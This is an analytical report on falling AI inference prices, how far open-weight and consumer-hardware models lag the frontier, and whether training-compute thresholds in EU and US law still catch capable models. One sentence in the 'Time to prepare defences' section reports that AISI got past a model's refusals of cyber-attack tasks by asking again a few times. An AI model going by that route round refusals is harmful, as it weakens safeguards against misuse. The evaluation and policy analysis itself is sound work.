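Algorithms account for about 70 per cent of the fall in price on GPQA Diamond and just under half in mathematics. These shares are calculated on a logarithmic scale, which allows a fair comparison of factors that multiply.

The three-fold figure is a residual, so it includes everything the other two factors miss. The hardware factor is especially weak. Gundlach and colleagues took it from an Epoch AI note by Rahman, whose title gives the trend as 30 per cent more performance per dollar each year. Using that factor of 1.3 instead of 1.4 would raise the share for algorithms to about 3.5-fold.

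There could be a larger error in the opposite direction, because a measure based on arithmetic can miss improvements in memory and in the links between chips. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, capacity for agentic inference grew 1.8 times as much as raw computing capacity in the year to November 2026. If the same had been true in 2024 and 2025, without a matching rise in chip prices, hardware would account for a factor of about 2.5 and algorithms for only 1.8.

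Other evidence also allows for a figure lower than three-fold a year. Gundlach and colleagues' 90 per cent intervals run from 1.5 to 6.8 for GPQA Diamond and from 1.4 to 7.9 for mathematics. When they included all open-weight models, the fall due to algorithms on GPQA Diamond disappeared. They suggest that many developers were aiming for speed or for abilities that this test does not measure. If so, the three-fold figure describes the best models available, not the typical one. They also cite work on energy use by Saad-Falcon and colleagues, which found a 3.1-fold gain from 2023 to 2025 with hardware held constant, or about 1.8-fold a year.

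The figure could also be too low. If OpenAI or Google improved its private methods faster than open-weight developers improved theirs, this approach would attribute the difference to competition. In an earlier analysis, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues avoided the hardware adjustment by comparing the current prices of old and new open-weight models, since providers now run all of them on modern chips. They found three- to four-fold falls with a regression and about 12-fold falls when they grouped models by score. Three-fold a year is a reasonable central estimate, but the evidence would also fit two-fold or six-fold.

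"Algorithms" here covers better training data, distillation, mixture-of-experts designs, quantisation and better scheduling of requests. Quantisation and scheduling lower the cost without reducing the number of operations, so an authority can't assume that the FLOP needed for a task also fall threefold a year.

Some of these savings, such as those from distillation and training small models for longer, also depend on training compute. If frontier training stopped, improvements to serving software could continue, but distillation would eventually run out of better models to copy.

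### Subsidies, profit margins and benchmark tuning

In a comment on the summary by Roodman and Bye, Nils Lehr pointed out that investors have allowed AI companies to run large losses. If companies sell below cost, prices may be falling partly because investors are subsidizing them.

A constant subsidy would lower every price by the same proportion and leave the trend unchanged. A growing subsidy could make prices fall over time, but it could not explain most of this fall. If prices had started equal to costs and fallen 13-fold a year while costs stayed the same, they would cover 8 per cent of costs after one year and 0.6 per cent after two.

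Measured costs also point to a real decline. In March 2023, GPT-4's price was $37.50 per million tokens, averaged over input and output. In 2025, LMSYS ran DeepSeek's V3 model, which scores much higher than GPT-4 on GPQA Diamond, for an estimated $0.20 per million output tokens. Even if nine-tenths of GPT-4's price had been profit, the cost would have fallen nearly 19-fold in about two years, or roughly four-fold a year.

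Shrinking profit margins are a more serious problem for the three-fold estimate. *Observations About LLM Inference Pricing* also discusses DeepSeek's reported theoretical profit of 545 per cent, which suggests that even a cheap provider may charge well above cost. If the cheapest providers had all started with that margin and lost it over the 19 months that Gundlach and colleagues studied, prices would have fallen about 3.2-fold a year with no technical progress. This is an extreme case, because DeepSeek's profit was only theoretical and competing hosts had probably never earned that much. A smaller fall in margins could still account for part of the residual.

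The Luna price cut shows how hard it is to tell how much of a fall in price is due to algorithms. OpenAI attributed the 80 per cent cut to greater efficiency. *How GPT‑5.6 fuses frontier intelligence with frontier efficiency* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that rewritten kernels, the low-level programs that carry out a model's calculations on a chip, lowered the cost of serving by 20 per cent, and that better speculative decoding made token generation more than 15 per cent more efficient. If these gains multiply, they save about 30 per cent, far less than the price cut. OpenAI mentions other savings, such as those from spreading requests more evenly between chips, but does not quantify them.

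The cut came within weeks of Luna's launch, which suggests that competition played a part. *AI companies are now racing to the bottom* (Tom's Hardware) links it to pressure from Chinese models such as Moonshot's Kimi K3 and DeepSeek's V4 Flash. OpenAI estimates that Luna matches the leading models of a year earlier at about 6 per cent of the cost per task. This 17-fold fall covers a longer period and is closer to the general trend.

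Benchmark tuning probably exaggerates the fall in price. Developers sometimes train on test questions by accident, or choose training material to suit a particular test, and Epoch AI thought this had become more common since 2024. The problem is worst for the small, distilled models that often set the lowest price. Epoch AI notes that they do disproportionately well on benchmarks and seem more brittle in other uses. A model that reaches the same score for a hundredth of the cost may therefore be a poor replacement for the more expensive one in real work.

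Tuning models to benchmarks is unlikely to explain the whole fall, because costs also fell quickly on WeirdML, an unusual benchmark that developers presumably had little reason to train for. But none of these studies measures the full cost of finished work. Another reader of Roodman and Bye's summary, who writes as Mira, noted that a business also pays for failed attempts, checking and the person who approves the result. Mira expected that total to fall much more slowly.

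### Why using the best model costs more each year

Always using the best available model has become more expensive. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running whichever model held the record on each benchmark at the time rose 3- to 18-fold a year. In an extreme case, OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task in 2024 running o3 at high effort on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles.

Both trends can hold because one is the price of a fixed result and the other is the price of the best result available. Suppose a given amount of inference becomes ten times cheaper in a year, but a new record takes 100 times as much inference as the old one. The new record then costs ten times what the old one did when it was set, while matching the old record costs a tenth of what it did then.

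This extra spending accounts for more of the progress on some tasks than on others. On GPQA Diamond, scores improved about half as fast when Gundlach and colleagues held the cost constant. Higher spending made much less difference on the mathematics and software tests. In mathematics, a model that cost $0.10 to run on the benchmark could roughly match the score of a model that had cost $1.00 three months earlier.

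The 3- to 18-fold range is less well supported than the estimates of falling costs. It is based on only five to seven record-setting models per benchmark. Reasoning models also arrived during the period and abruptly raised the number of tokens per answer, so the rise may not continue at that rate.

The second-best model can be nearly as good as the best and much cheaper. In July 2026, Claude Fable 5 led the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index with 60 points, and GPT-5.6 Sol had 59. Sol cost $1.04 per task, about a third as much as Fable 5, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol nearly matches Fable 5 on aggregated benchmarks*.

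Ord and Epoch AI disagree about how long new capabilities stay expensive. Ord argues that reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its successes, helps mainly by teaching the model to use longer outputs well. Longer outputs raise the cost of every use, whereas training is a one-off expense. Epoch AI accepts much of this for newly released models, but replies that Ord compared only models that were state of the art when they appeared, and so did not measure how quickly the same ability became cheaper afterwards.

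The savings may slow, as Epoch AI acknowledges, because models can probably shrink only so far before they lose the ability to carry out long and varied tasks. Better hardware and serving methods could still reduce the cost of running models of that minimum size.

### From $3,000 to $30

The choice of rate makes a difference of years. Suppose that a new model can do a task for $3,000, and that the task becomes affordable to many more people at $30. That is a 100-fold fall, and the waiting time is:

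- years = log(100) ÷ log(annual fall)

If the price falls 13-fold a year, the task will cost $30 after 1.8 years. At three-fold a year, that will take 4.2 years. The price also falls more slowly as a capability ages. If the decline starts at 66 per cent a quarter and slows steadily to 32 per cent a quarter over two years, the first 100-fold fall takes about a year and a half. At 32 per cent a quarter, the rate Roodman and Bye found after two years, another 100-fold fall would take three years.

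The 13-fold rate fits a customer who can switch to the cheapest provider and benefit from every source of savings. The three-fold rate better fits someone who runs open-weight models on chips they already own, since cheaper new hardware and lower profit margins elsewhere don't reduce their costs. This rate is also much less certain. Across Gundlach and colleagues' interval for GPQA Diamond, the same fall from $3,000 to $30 would take between 2.4 and nearly 11 years.

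## Who can run capable models as inference gets cheaper?

When the price of a task falls from $3,000 to $30, many more people can afford it, and those who could already pay $3,000 can do more with the same money. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2025), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, distinguish these two effects of greater efficiency. The access effect lets more people and organisations reach a given level of performance. The performance effect lets each person or organisation reach a higher level for the same money.

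Pilz and colleagues describe three groups: large investors who advance the frontier, secondary actors such as companies that build AI into their products, and individuals or academics with little compute. If these groups can spend $100 million, $1 million and $10,000 on training, and efficiency improves tenfold a year, the second group can afford a capability that costs $100 million today after two years, and the third group can afford it after four. After those four years, the large investors can train a model that would cost $1 trillion at today's efficiency. They therefore tend to reach new capabilities first, including dangerous ones, and can keep their lead while older capabilities spread.

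Pilz and colleagues write about training, but the two effects they describe also apply to inference. A given answer gets cheaper, so more people can afford it. A given inference budget also buys better answers, because it pays for a stronger model or for more reasoning on each task. Pilz and colleagues add that whoever has the most compute can run the most copies of a model, and keeps this advantage even when others have an equally good model.

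For simplicity, they assume that each group uses only models it has trained itself, and they acknowledge that published weights break this assumption. Someone who downloads a model pays none of its training cost, so everyone with suitable hardware can have the capability on the day of release, rather than gradually as training gets cheaper. Training costs still limit how many developers could produce such a model, but only one of them needs to publish it. After that, memory and the cost of inference determine who can use it.

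Inference can also be bought in small amounts. Half a training run may be worth little, but someone can spend $5 on answers from the same model that a bank uses. A developer's paid service can give small users access to new capabilities immediately, though on the developer's terms. A small budget then limits how many tasks they can run, and how much reasoning each task gets, more than which model they can use.

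### Models that fit on one graphics card

In August 2025 Epoch AI compared the best open-weight models that fit on one consumer graphics card with the best models of any kind. It fitted a trend line to each group's scores and measured the average time gap between the two lines.

| Test | What it measures | Average lag |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | A combination of several tests | 6.3 months |
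| MMLU-Pro | Broad knowledge and reasoning | 7.3 months |
| GPQA Diamond | PhD-level science | 7.4 months |
| LMArena | Users' preferences between models' answers | 12.4 months |

EXAONE 4.0, a 32-billion-parameter model from the South Korean company LG, is typical. In July 2025 it scored 74 per cent on GPQA Diamond, about the same as OpenAI's o1 had scored seven months earlier. By then xAI's Grok 4 had reached 87 per cent.

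A GPU's memory limits the size of the model it can run. Epoch AI assumed 4-bit weights and reserved about 9 GB for the key-value cache and other overhead. That leaves room for about 28 billion parameters on Nvidia's 24 GB RTX 4090 and 40 billion on the 32 GB RTX 5090, which cost under $2,500. The cache allowance covers 8,000 tokens, but Epoch AI noted that reasoning models could average 20,000 tokens of output. By the same formula, an RTX 5090 would then hold only about 25 billion parameters. Epoch AI also warned that the lag behind frontier models may be somewhat longer in real use because of benchmark tuning in small models.

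Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a list of its research that runs to late October 2026, includes no newer estimate of this kind. Rough checks against other data do not suggest that the lag has shrunk. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one score. Alibaba's 35-billion-parameter version of Qwen 3.5, released in February 2026, is small enough to run on an RTX 5090. In the index data that Epoch AI published in May 2026, a hosted version of this model scores 145, while OpenAI's o3, released ten months before it, scores 147. At face value, the Qwen model was at least ten months behind when it was released, although the margins of error are wide and a better model of similar size may have existed.

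Data from Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, provide a second check. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports that, in Mozilla's data to 1 September 2026, the best open model that ran on one graphics processor scored 40 on the Artificial Analysis index, 23 points below the leader. OpenAI had released GPT-5.4 nearly six months before that date. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) gives GPT-5.4 a score of at least 51 on almost the same version of the index, at least 11 points above the best single-processor model.

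Small models have nonetheless improved quickly. *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* (2026) tracked the best open-weight model that could run on the most expensive MacBook Pro, whose memory stayed at 128 GB throughout. The best model's score rose from 10 in May 2024 to 47 in May 2026. A 27-billion-parameter Qwen model that takes up 15 GB scored 46, so someone with a gaming card could run a model almost as good. The scores come from full-precision versions, and a 4-bit copy typically loses one to three points. This is the access effect on nearly unchanged hardware, but frontier models also improved over those two years, so these gains do not mean the lag shortened.

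*The Desktop Frontier* (Osman, 2026) forecasts that a single RTX 5090 will match GLM-5.2, a leading Chinese open-weight model released in June 2026, in roughly 18 months. GLM-5.2 was itself more than three months behind closed models, so a gaming card would reach its level of capability nearly two years after closed models first did. This is one vendor's guess, but together with the other comparisons it makes a lag of a year or more for consumer hardware at least as plausible as the lower end of Epoch AI's range.

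### The best open-weight models of any size

Larger open-weight models come closer to the frontier. Epoch AI has measured how far they lag, twice on its general index and once for cyber skills. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) also tested cyber skills in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. Mozilla used data from METR, a research organisation that measures the length of tasks that models can complete. Sebastian Raschka, an engineer, compares each open-weight model on its release date with earlier closed models. HeadTopics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？* summarises the results up to December 2026.

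| Source | Period or date | Skills | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | January 2023 to October 2025 | General | 3 months |
| Epoch AI | January to May 2026 | General | 4 months |
| AISI | Mid-2026 | Cyber | 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 in 2025 |
| Mozilla, in Tom's Hardware | September 2026 | Length of tasks | 4.4 months |
| Epoch AI | October 2026 | Cyber | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka, in HeadTopics | May 2024 to December 2026 | General | Mostly 2 to 6 months at release |

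The estimates differ partly because they define the lag differently. Raschka measures it on the day an open-weight model comes out, when it is shortest. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, came out 64 days after a closed model first reached its score. By 3 December it was still the best open-weight model, and the gap had grown to 93 days. Epoch AI averages over every day in the period, so its figure includes the wait between releases. But it counts an open model as level unless the closed one is significantly better, which makes the lag shorter. When Epoch AI required a higher score outright, the lag in early 2026 rose from four months to six.

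Public benchmarks also understate how far open models lag behind closed ones. *How far behind are open models?* found a lag of four to six months on nine public benchmarks, but eight to ten months on eight private ones, whose questions developers cannot see. Epoch AI acknowledges this problem and adds that closed developers sometimes hold back their most capable models. Open models are therefore probably more than four months behind the frontier.

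It is unclear whether open models' lag behind closed ones grew or shrank in 2026. Epoch AI's general index suggests a small increase and AISI's cyber tests suggest a decrease, but both changes are smaller than the differences between methods. Over a longer period, single releases have changed the gap a lot. Mozilla's figures, reported in Business Standard's *Open models match closed AI, but deployment remains real hurdle*, show closed models leading by 8 percentage points in January 2024 and by almost nothing in February 2025, after DeepSeek released R1. The lead then widened again to 3.3 points.

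A model that lags the frontier by a few months can still be much less capable when the frontier is advancing quickly. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, judged that GLM-5.2 probably had the strongest cyber capabilities of any open-weight model at its release, but that it was significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models.

Few people who download the largest models can run them on their own machines. Moonshot's Kimi K3 takes up about 1.56 terabytes, and the set-up for running it in Mozilla's report uses at least 64 AI chips. An RTX 5090, a consumer graphics card, has room for about 23 GB of weights, so K3 would have to shrink nearly 70-fold to fit. Even the best open model that ran on a single server was 10 points behind the leader on the Artificial Analysis index.

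Most users of these models will therefore rent access from a hosting company, which can be very cheap. In July 2026, an average task in Artificial Analysis's tests cost $0.04 with DeepSeek's most capable model, $0.95 with Kimi K3 and $2.75 with Anthropic's Claude Fable, according to Hindustan Times' *America’s AI labs are under threat from cheap Chinese rivals*.

Cheaper inference does more to help capable models run on consumer hardware sooner than to help open-weight models catch up with closed ones. How quickly they catch up depends mainly on training and on whether a developer is willing to publish the weights. Methods that make models and their caches smaller then determine how soon a gaming card can run a model with the same ability.

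### What slows the spread

Memory is the main physical limit for people who want to run models themselves. The top MacBook Pro's maximum memory did not increase over three generations of chips, and the 2026 memory chip shortage made extra capacity expensive just as the best open-weight models began to need more. Longer texts also need a larger cache, and those beyond about 10,000 tokens slow generation on the laptop by 30 to 50 per cent. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce them, which could slow the fall in prices for people who rent compute instead.

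A lack of skills is a weaker barrier. Business Standard (2026) reports that in Mozilla's survey of more than 1,400 developers, 51 per cent of organisations that adopted open models got them into production, compared with 63 per cent for closed models. Mozilla, which promotes open models, attributes the difference to tooling and trust. The survey probably overstates the obstacle for hobbyists and criminals, because they may need a system that works only some of the time, while a company needs one that works reliably for its customers.

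Frontier models can also supply some of the missing skill. *OpenJarvis* (2026) describes a system in which a cloud model uses records of a local model's performance to improve the software around it. The local model then runs without calls to the cloud. Even without this help, local set-ups matched or beat cloud models on four of eight benchmarks.

Open models lag further behind closed models on long tasks. On AISI's narrow cyber tasks, which test one skill at a time, GLM-5.2 performed about as well as closed models released four months earlier. In AISI's simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released nearly seven months before it. DeepSeek's V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been at the cyber frontier. AISI treats these results as weaker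 evidence because it has few such simulations and could not tell whether the models lacked cyber skill or the ability to carry out a long plan. The simulated networks also had no active defenders.

Those were large models on data-centre hardware. Someone with one machine is also limited by speed. AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens per attempt. If a tenth of them were output and a laptop generated 50 tokens a second, generating the output alone would take more than two days per attempt, while a large operator could run hundreds of attempts in parallel.

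### Time to prepare defences

The lag gives governments and companies time to prepare. Pilz and colleagues describe a "critical period" for regulation and defence between the discovery of a dangerous capability and its spread to malicious users. AISI applies the idea to cyber security, where defenders with access to the best closed models can find and fix weaknesses before attackers get similar capabilities without the same safeguards.

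This window can be shorter than the measured lag. It opens only when someone notices the capability, and Pilz and colleagues point out that developers may miss a dangerous one until the model is in wide use. It starts to close when an open-weight model with the same capability becomes available on rented servers, long before anyone can run one on a gaming card. A developer can lengthen the window by giving defenders access before the general release.

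Epoch AI concluded in *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (2025) that frontier capabilities would probably be widely available and unrestricted in less than a year. AISI puts the delay for cyber skills at four to seven months. After that, cost is a weak barrier. On tasks that both models solved every time, Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and V4-Pro cost $0.28. V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, but AISI got past the refusals by asking again a few times.

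In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned published security fixes for Firefox into working attacks before users received the update, for roughly $1,000 each. If that cost falls 3- to 13-fold a year, then a year later the same attack will cost about $80 to $330. Defenders may not be able to keep up. Papadatos, a critic of open release, argues in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* that a hospital cannot change its tactics in a week, as a ransomware gang can.

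In *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly* (2026), the economist Alex Tabarrok argues that the "open-model threat" is smaller than it appears because frontier models are also becoming cheaper to run at any given level of performance. He does not define the threat, but his argument seems to be about commercial competition. Customers have less reason to choose an open model if a closed one is better and costs about the same. Interconnects, a publication that follows open models, similarly argues that open models are always catching up because closed ones keep making more valuable tasks possible.

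The commercial evidence is mixed. OpenAI's 80 per cent price cut for GPT-5.6 Luna fits Tabarrok's argument, and closed providers earned 96 per cent of model revenue on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, between May and September 2025. But open models were still much cheaper per task in July 2026. From May to June 2026, use of leading Chinese models on OpenRouter tripled, while use of American ones rose by two-thirds.

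Tabarrok's point is much weaker as an argument about misuse. A lower price gives an attacker who wants a model without safeguards little reason to return to a closed one. Cheaper frontier models could still reduce the danger by letting defenders check more code and run more copies. Open models can also help defenders, as when Hugging Face, a company that hosts them, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a security breach. Its head, Clem Delangue, says that systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more, a claim Papadatos considers overstated.

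Pilz and colleagues argue that how much a better model helps defenders depends on the size of their lead and on whether the technology favours attack or defence. In network security, where the two sides compete directly, a lead of a few months and far more compute may help defenders a great deal. Such a lead may help less in biology. In their example, even a very capable protein model might not readily find a cure for a toxic agent that someone designed with a weaker model. Governments and suppliers would then have to rely on measures such as screening orders for synthetic DNA, and have them in place before open-weight models could be used to design such agents.

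## Do training-compute thresholds still identify the most capable models?

The main AI laws in Europe and the United States impose extra duties on developers based mostly on how much compute they used to train a model. A training-compute threshold can miss a capable model if better methods produced it with less training compute, or if its users make up for less training by running more inference. Cheaper inference matters mainly because it makes that extra inference affordable.

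### The legal thresholds

| Rule | Training compute above | Who owes the main duties | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP | Any provider of such a model in the EU | Enforceable since August 2026 |
| California's SB 53 | 10^26 operations | Developers with revenue above $500 million | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | 10^26 operations | Developers with revenue above $500 million | Takes effect in January 2027 |
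| US Executive Order 14110 | 10^26 operations | Any company training such a model | Revoked in January 2025 |

Under *Art 51* of the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if it has high-impact capabilities, which the law only presumes once training has taken more than 10^25 FLOP. The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model meeting the high-impact condition, or of learning that it will, according to the legal text in Hannes Snellman's *General-purpose AI models*. Digital Magazin's *GPAI Sicherheitsstandards* lists the further duties as risk assessment, tests for dangerous capabilities, cybersecurity and reports of serious incidents.

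These duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now evaluate models, restrict access to them, and fine providers up to 3 per cent of global turnover or €15 million (Stan 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Amendments that took effect in July 2026 postponed the Act's rules for high-risk AI systems but left the duties on general-purpose models in place (Mondaq, *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*).

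California's law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), addresses catastrophic risk, defined as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident such as an attack with a biological weapon. Every developer of a model trained with more than 10^26 operations must publish basic information about it on release and report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk and summarise their risk assessments, including those of models they use only internally. The law took effect on 1 January 2026, the date given in Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025).

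New York has copied both limits. The New York State Senate's amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. Large developers face penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

The original New York law covered models above 10^26 operations only if the compute had also cost more than $100 million, and it extended to models distilled from frontier models. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) reports that the amendments removed both provisions. Without the cost condition, the law will still cover models above 10^26 operations as better chips make training cheaper. At the chip speed in the European Commission's worked example, 10^26 operations take 57 million hours on H100 chips, or about $114 million at $2 an hour. Under the original law, a 12 per cent fall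 in chip rents would have exempted a model just above the compute threshold. Removing the distillation provision narrows the law, which no longer covers small models trained using larger ones.

The United States no longer has a federal compute threshold. President Biden's order of October 2023 required companies to report on models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Pistillo and colleagues call the order the first working example of a compute threshold. President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025.

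### Models on either side of the line

Developers rarely publish their training compute, so any list of models above the thresholds relies on estimates. Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok 4 took 5 × 10^26 FLOP to train, which is above every threshold. Ord estimates that its post-training alone took about 10^26 FLOP. Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model exceeds only the EU threshold, at 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP according to an estimate from the Austrian regulator RTR, cited by Digital Magazin.

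Many more models are passing the EU threshold as developers spend more on training. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in April that tens of models would probably exceed it in the coming months. Experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update the 2023 figure, but it had not committed to doing so.

Some capable models fall below the EU threshold. DeepSeek trained its V3 model, which activates 37 billion parameters per token, on 14.8 trillion tokens. At six operations per parameter per token, that took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, a third of the threshold and less than a tenth of the compute for Llama 3.1. Yet Zhao and colleagues describe V3's performance as comparable to Llama's or better. The EU's presumption therefore applies to Llama 3.1 but not to V3, even though the two are similarly capable. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, a reasoning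 model that anyone can download, is also below the threshold, at an estimated 4.9 × 10^24 FLOP.

Models that fit on a gaming card are unlikely to reach the thresholds. EXAONE 4.0, LG's 32-billion-parameter model, would need 52 trillion training tokens to reach 10^25 FLOP and 520 trillion to reach 10^26.

Larger open-weight models may also fall outside the American laws. DeepSeek's V4-Pro, which AISI chose for its cyber tests, activates about 49 billion parameters. It would cross the EU threshold if trained on 34 trillion tokens, which is plausible for a model of its kind, but would need 340 trillion to reach the American threshold of 10^26. Reinforcement learning would add to the total, but it would have to use several times as much compute as pre-training to make up the difference.

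Developers with small budgets have a strong reason to train efficiently. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* notes that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in one year as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. Zhipu makes GLM-5.2, which was only months behind closed models at release. Some models below the thresholds, such as gpt-oss-120b, owe part of their performance to long reasoning, but V3 matched Llama 3.1 without it, so better training alone can put a capable model below a fixed threshold.

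### Making up for less training with more inference

Ord argues that inference scaling weakens the thresholds further. In his example, a 10,000-fold increase in inference compute might let a model trained with 10^24 FLOP match one trained with 10^27. The first model would have been trained with a tenth of the compute that triggers the EU's presumption, yet it would perform like a model trained with ten times California's threshold.

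Ord's factor of 1,000 is consistent with the estimate he cites, that ten times more inference compute can be worth three to ten times more pre-training compute. At that rate, four successive tenfold increases in inference compute would be worth between 81 and 10,000 times more pre-training compute. This calculation assumes that the gains continue through all four increases.

The smaller model's inference compute looks less extreme when compared with the larger model's. If developers follow the Chinchilla rule of 20 training tokens per parameter, 10^24 FLOP trains a model with about 91 billion parameters, and 10^27 FLOP trains one with 2.9 trillion. The smaller model does about 1/32 of the arithmetic per token. If it runs 10,000 times its normal amount of inference, it uses about 320 times as much compute on a task as the larger model would.

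Ord expects people to increase inference first for a few important tasks, where they might multiply it by as much as 100,000. Most businesses could not afford that for everyday work, but someone who wants a single piece of information, such as how to obtain a chemical weapon, has only a few tasks to pay for.

Ord cites OpenAI's o3 as evidence that developers are extending the useful range, since it could use 10,000 times more compute than o1-mini, the company's smallest reasoning model. He also suggests that OpenAI's deep research tool, which is based on o3, may well outperform a system pre-trained with 10^26 FLOP while technically remaining below that threshold. He gives no direct comparison to support this judgement.

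He does not conclude that governments should abandon thresholds. Models with more training can also benefit from extra inference, so the most capable ones will probably still have used a lot of training compute. With current methods, extra inference also stops helping beyond a certain point.

### The exchange rate and its limits

How much inference replaces a given amount of training depends on the task. Villalobos and Atkinson (2023), in *Trading off compute in training and inference*, examined five techniques, including repeated attempts, search through possible moves in a game, and step-by-step reasoning. Their estimates, relative to models such as GPT-4, were:

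| Kind of task | Reduction in training compute | Increase in inference compute |
|---|---|---|
| Most language tasks without specific facts or very narrow skills | About 10-fold | 10- to 100-fold |
| Tasks with sequential reasoning or easier sub-tasks | About 100-fold | 100- to 1,000-fold |
| Tasks with cheaply checked answers and many parallel attempts | 1,000- to 10,000-fold | 100,000- to 1,000,000-fold |

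Only the last row includes a trade as large as Ord's, and that trade requires at least ten times as much inference as he assumes. Villalobos and Atkinson had seen trades that large only in programming problems and formal mathematical proofs.

A simple calculation shows why checking matters so much. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one correct answer in k attempts is:

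- chance of success = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A model that succeeds on 1 per cent of attempts has a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts and a 95 per cent chance in 300. If it has no chance of succeeding on any single attempt, more attempts will not help. A correct answer is also useful only if someone can identify it. A program can test computer code automatically, but a proposed toxin is harder to check. Villalobos and Atkinson found that when answers were hard to check, repeated attempts could make up for at most a tenfold difference in training compute, and this took about 28 times more inference compute.

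In some cases, inference compute also becomes a weaker substitute for training compute as models improve. When Villalobos and Atkinson trained programs to play the board game Hex, weaker programs could replace a tenfold increase in training with about 40 times more search. Near perfect play, more search could no longer replace training because the programs needed both.

Combining techniques extends the range less than one might expect, because techniques that work in similar ways interfere with each other. Villalobos and Atkinson thought combinations could usually save a factor of 100 to 1,000 in compute. They wrote before the first reasoning models, so the range may be different for current models. Epoch AI's later *Train once deploy many* still describes the trade-off as limited, often to a few orders of magnitude.

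Developers can also use more training compute to reduce the compute needed for inference. Villalobos and Atkinson estimated that using 10 to 100 times more training compute could cut inference compute at least tenfold. Developers make this trade when they train a small model on far more text than the Chinchilla rule recommends. Demand for cheap inference can therefore push a model over a legal threshold without making it more capable than a larger model that falls below the threshold. A regulator who compares the two by training compute alone may overrate the model built for cheap inference.

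### A test on recent models

In August 2026, Ruiloba Portilla tested Ord's argument on recent models in research for MIRI, whose governance team has proposed an international ban on training runs above 10^24 FLOP. He combined test results from Artificial Analysis with Epoch AI's estimates of training compute. The main comparison used four benchmarks: GPQA Diamond, the AIME mathematics competition, Humanity's Last Exam (difficult academic questions), and a test of reasoning over long documents. He grouped the results by training compute and by the number of tokens the models wrote, then averaged the ten best scores in each group.

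In every half-year period examined, scores rose with the number of tokens, but by less and less, and then levelled off. Groups with more training compute also scored higher at any given number of tokens. If these patterns hold, a developer needs a lot of compute for both training and inference to get the best results, and a model with less training cannot catch up just by generating more tokens.

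Over part of the range, however, extra inference can make up for less training compute. To score 70 per cent on GPQA Diamond, models trained with about 10^25 FLOP needed 111,300 tokens, while those trained with about 10^24 needed 1.6 million. Ruiloba Portilla gives the difference as 1.4 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 25, but his token counts differ by a factor of only 14, or 1.16 orders of magnitude. He may have divided 14 by ten instead of taking its logarithm. The smaller models therefore look like better substitutes than he concluded, though both factors are within Villalobos and Atkinson's range of 10 to 100.

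Token counts also overstate how much more compute the smaller models used, because a smaller model usually uses less compute per token. Under the Chinchilla rule, a model with a tenth of the training compute has about a third of the parameters, so 14 times as many tokens would take only 4.5 times as much compute. The difference in compute per token can be much smaller for mixture-of-experts models. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b took nine times as much compute to train as gpt-oss-20b, but it activates 5.1 billion parameters per token compared with 3.6 billion. If the models in the GPQA Diamond comparison had the same ratio of active parameters, 14 times as many tokens would take about ten times as much compute.

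The data are too coarse to give a precise exchange rate between training and inference compute. Each group spans half an order of magnitude in training compute, so models from groups a nominal factor of 10 apart can differ by about 3-fold to 32-fold. The training-compute figures for most closed models are estimates. The groups also mix models from different dates, and a recent small model may do well because of better training methods rather than longer outputs.

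GPQA Diamond has 198 questions, so if the token counts cover one pass through the test, the larger models wrote about 560 tokens per question and the smaller ones about 8,100. In that case, the larger models were probably answering with little reasoning, while the smaller ones had learned to reason at length. Letting an older small model write more might therefore not produce the same result.

On the long-document test, models trained with 10^23 to 10^24 FLOP needed about ten times as many tokens to reach the same score as models trained with 10^24 to 10^25 FLOP. This result roughly agrees with the one for GPQA Diamond, but it has the same weaknesses.

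A comparison of the two gpt-oss models avoids some of these problems, since OpenAI released them on the same day. The larger model scored higher at every level of reasoning effort. It also gained more from extra tokens on the harder benchmarks. On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, a given increase in tokens raised its score 5.15 times as much as the smaller model's. On tau2-bench, a test of dealing with customers, the smaller model gained more. Ruiloba Portilla suggests that the smaller model can score well on easier problems without further scaling. These comparisons use just two data points for each model, one at low effort and one at high, so a small change in a score could alter the ratio considerably.

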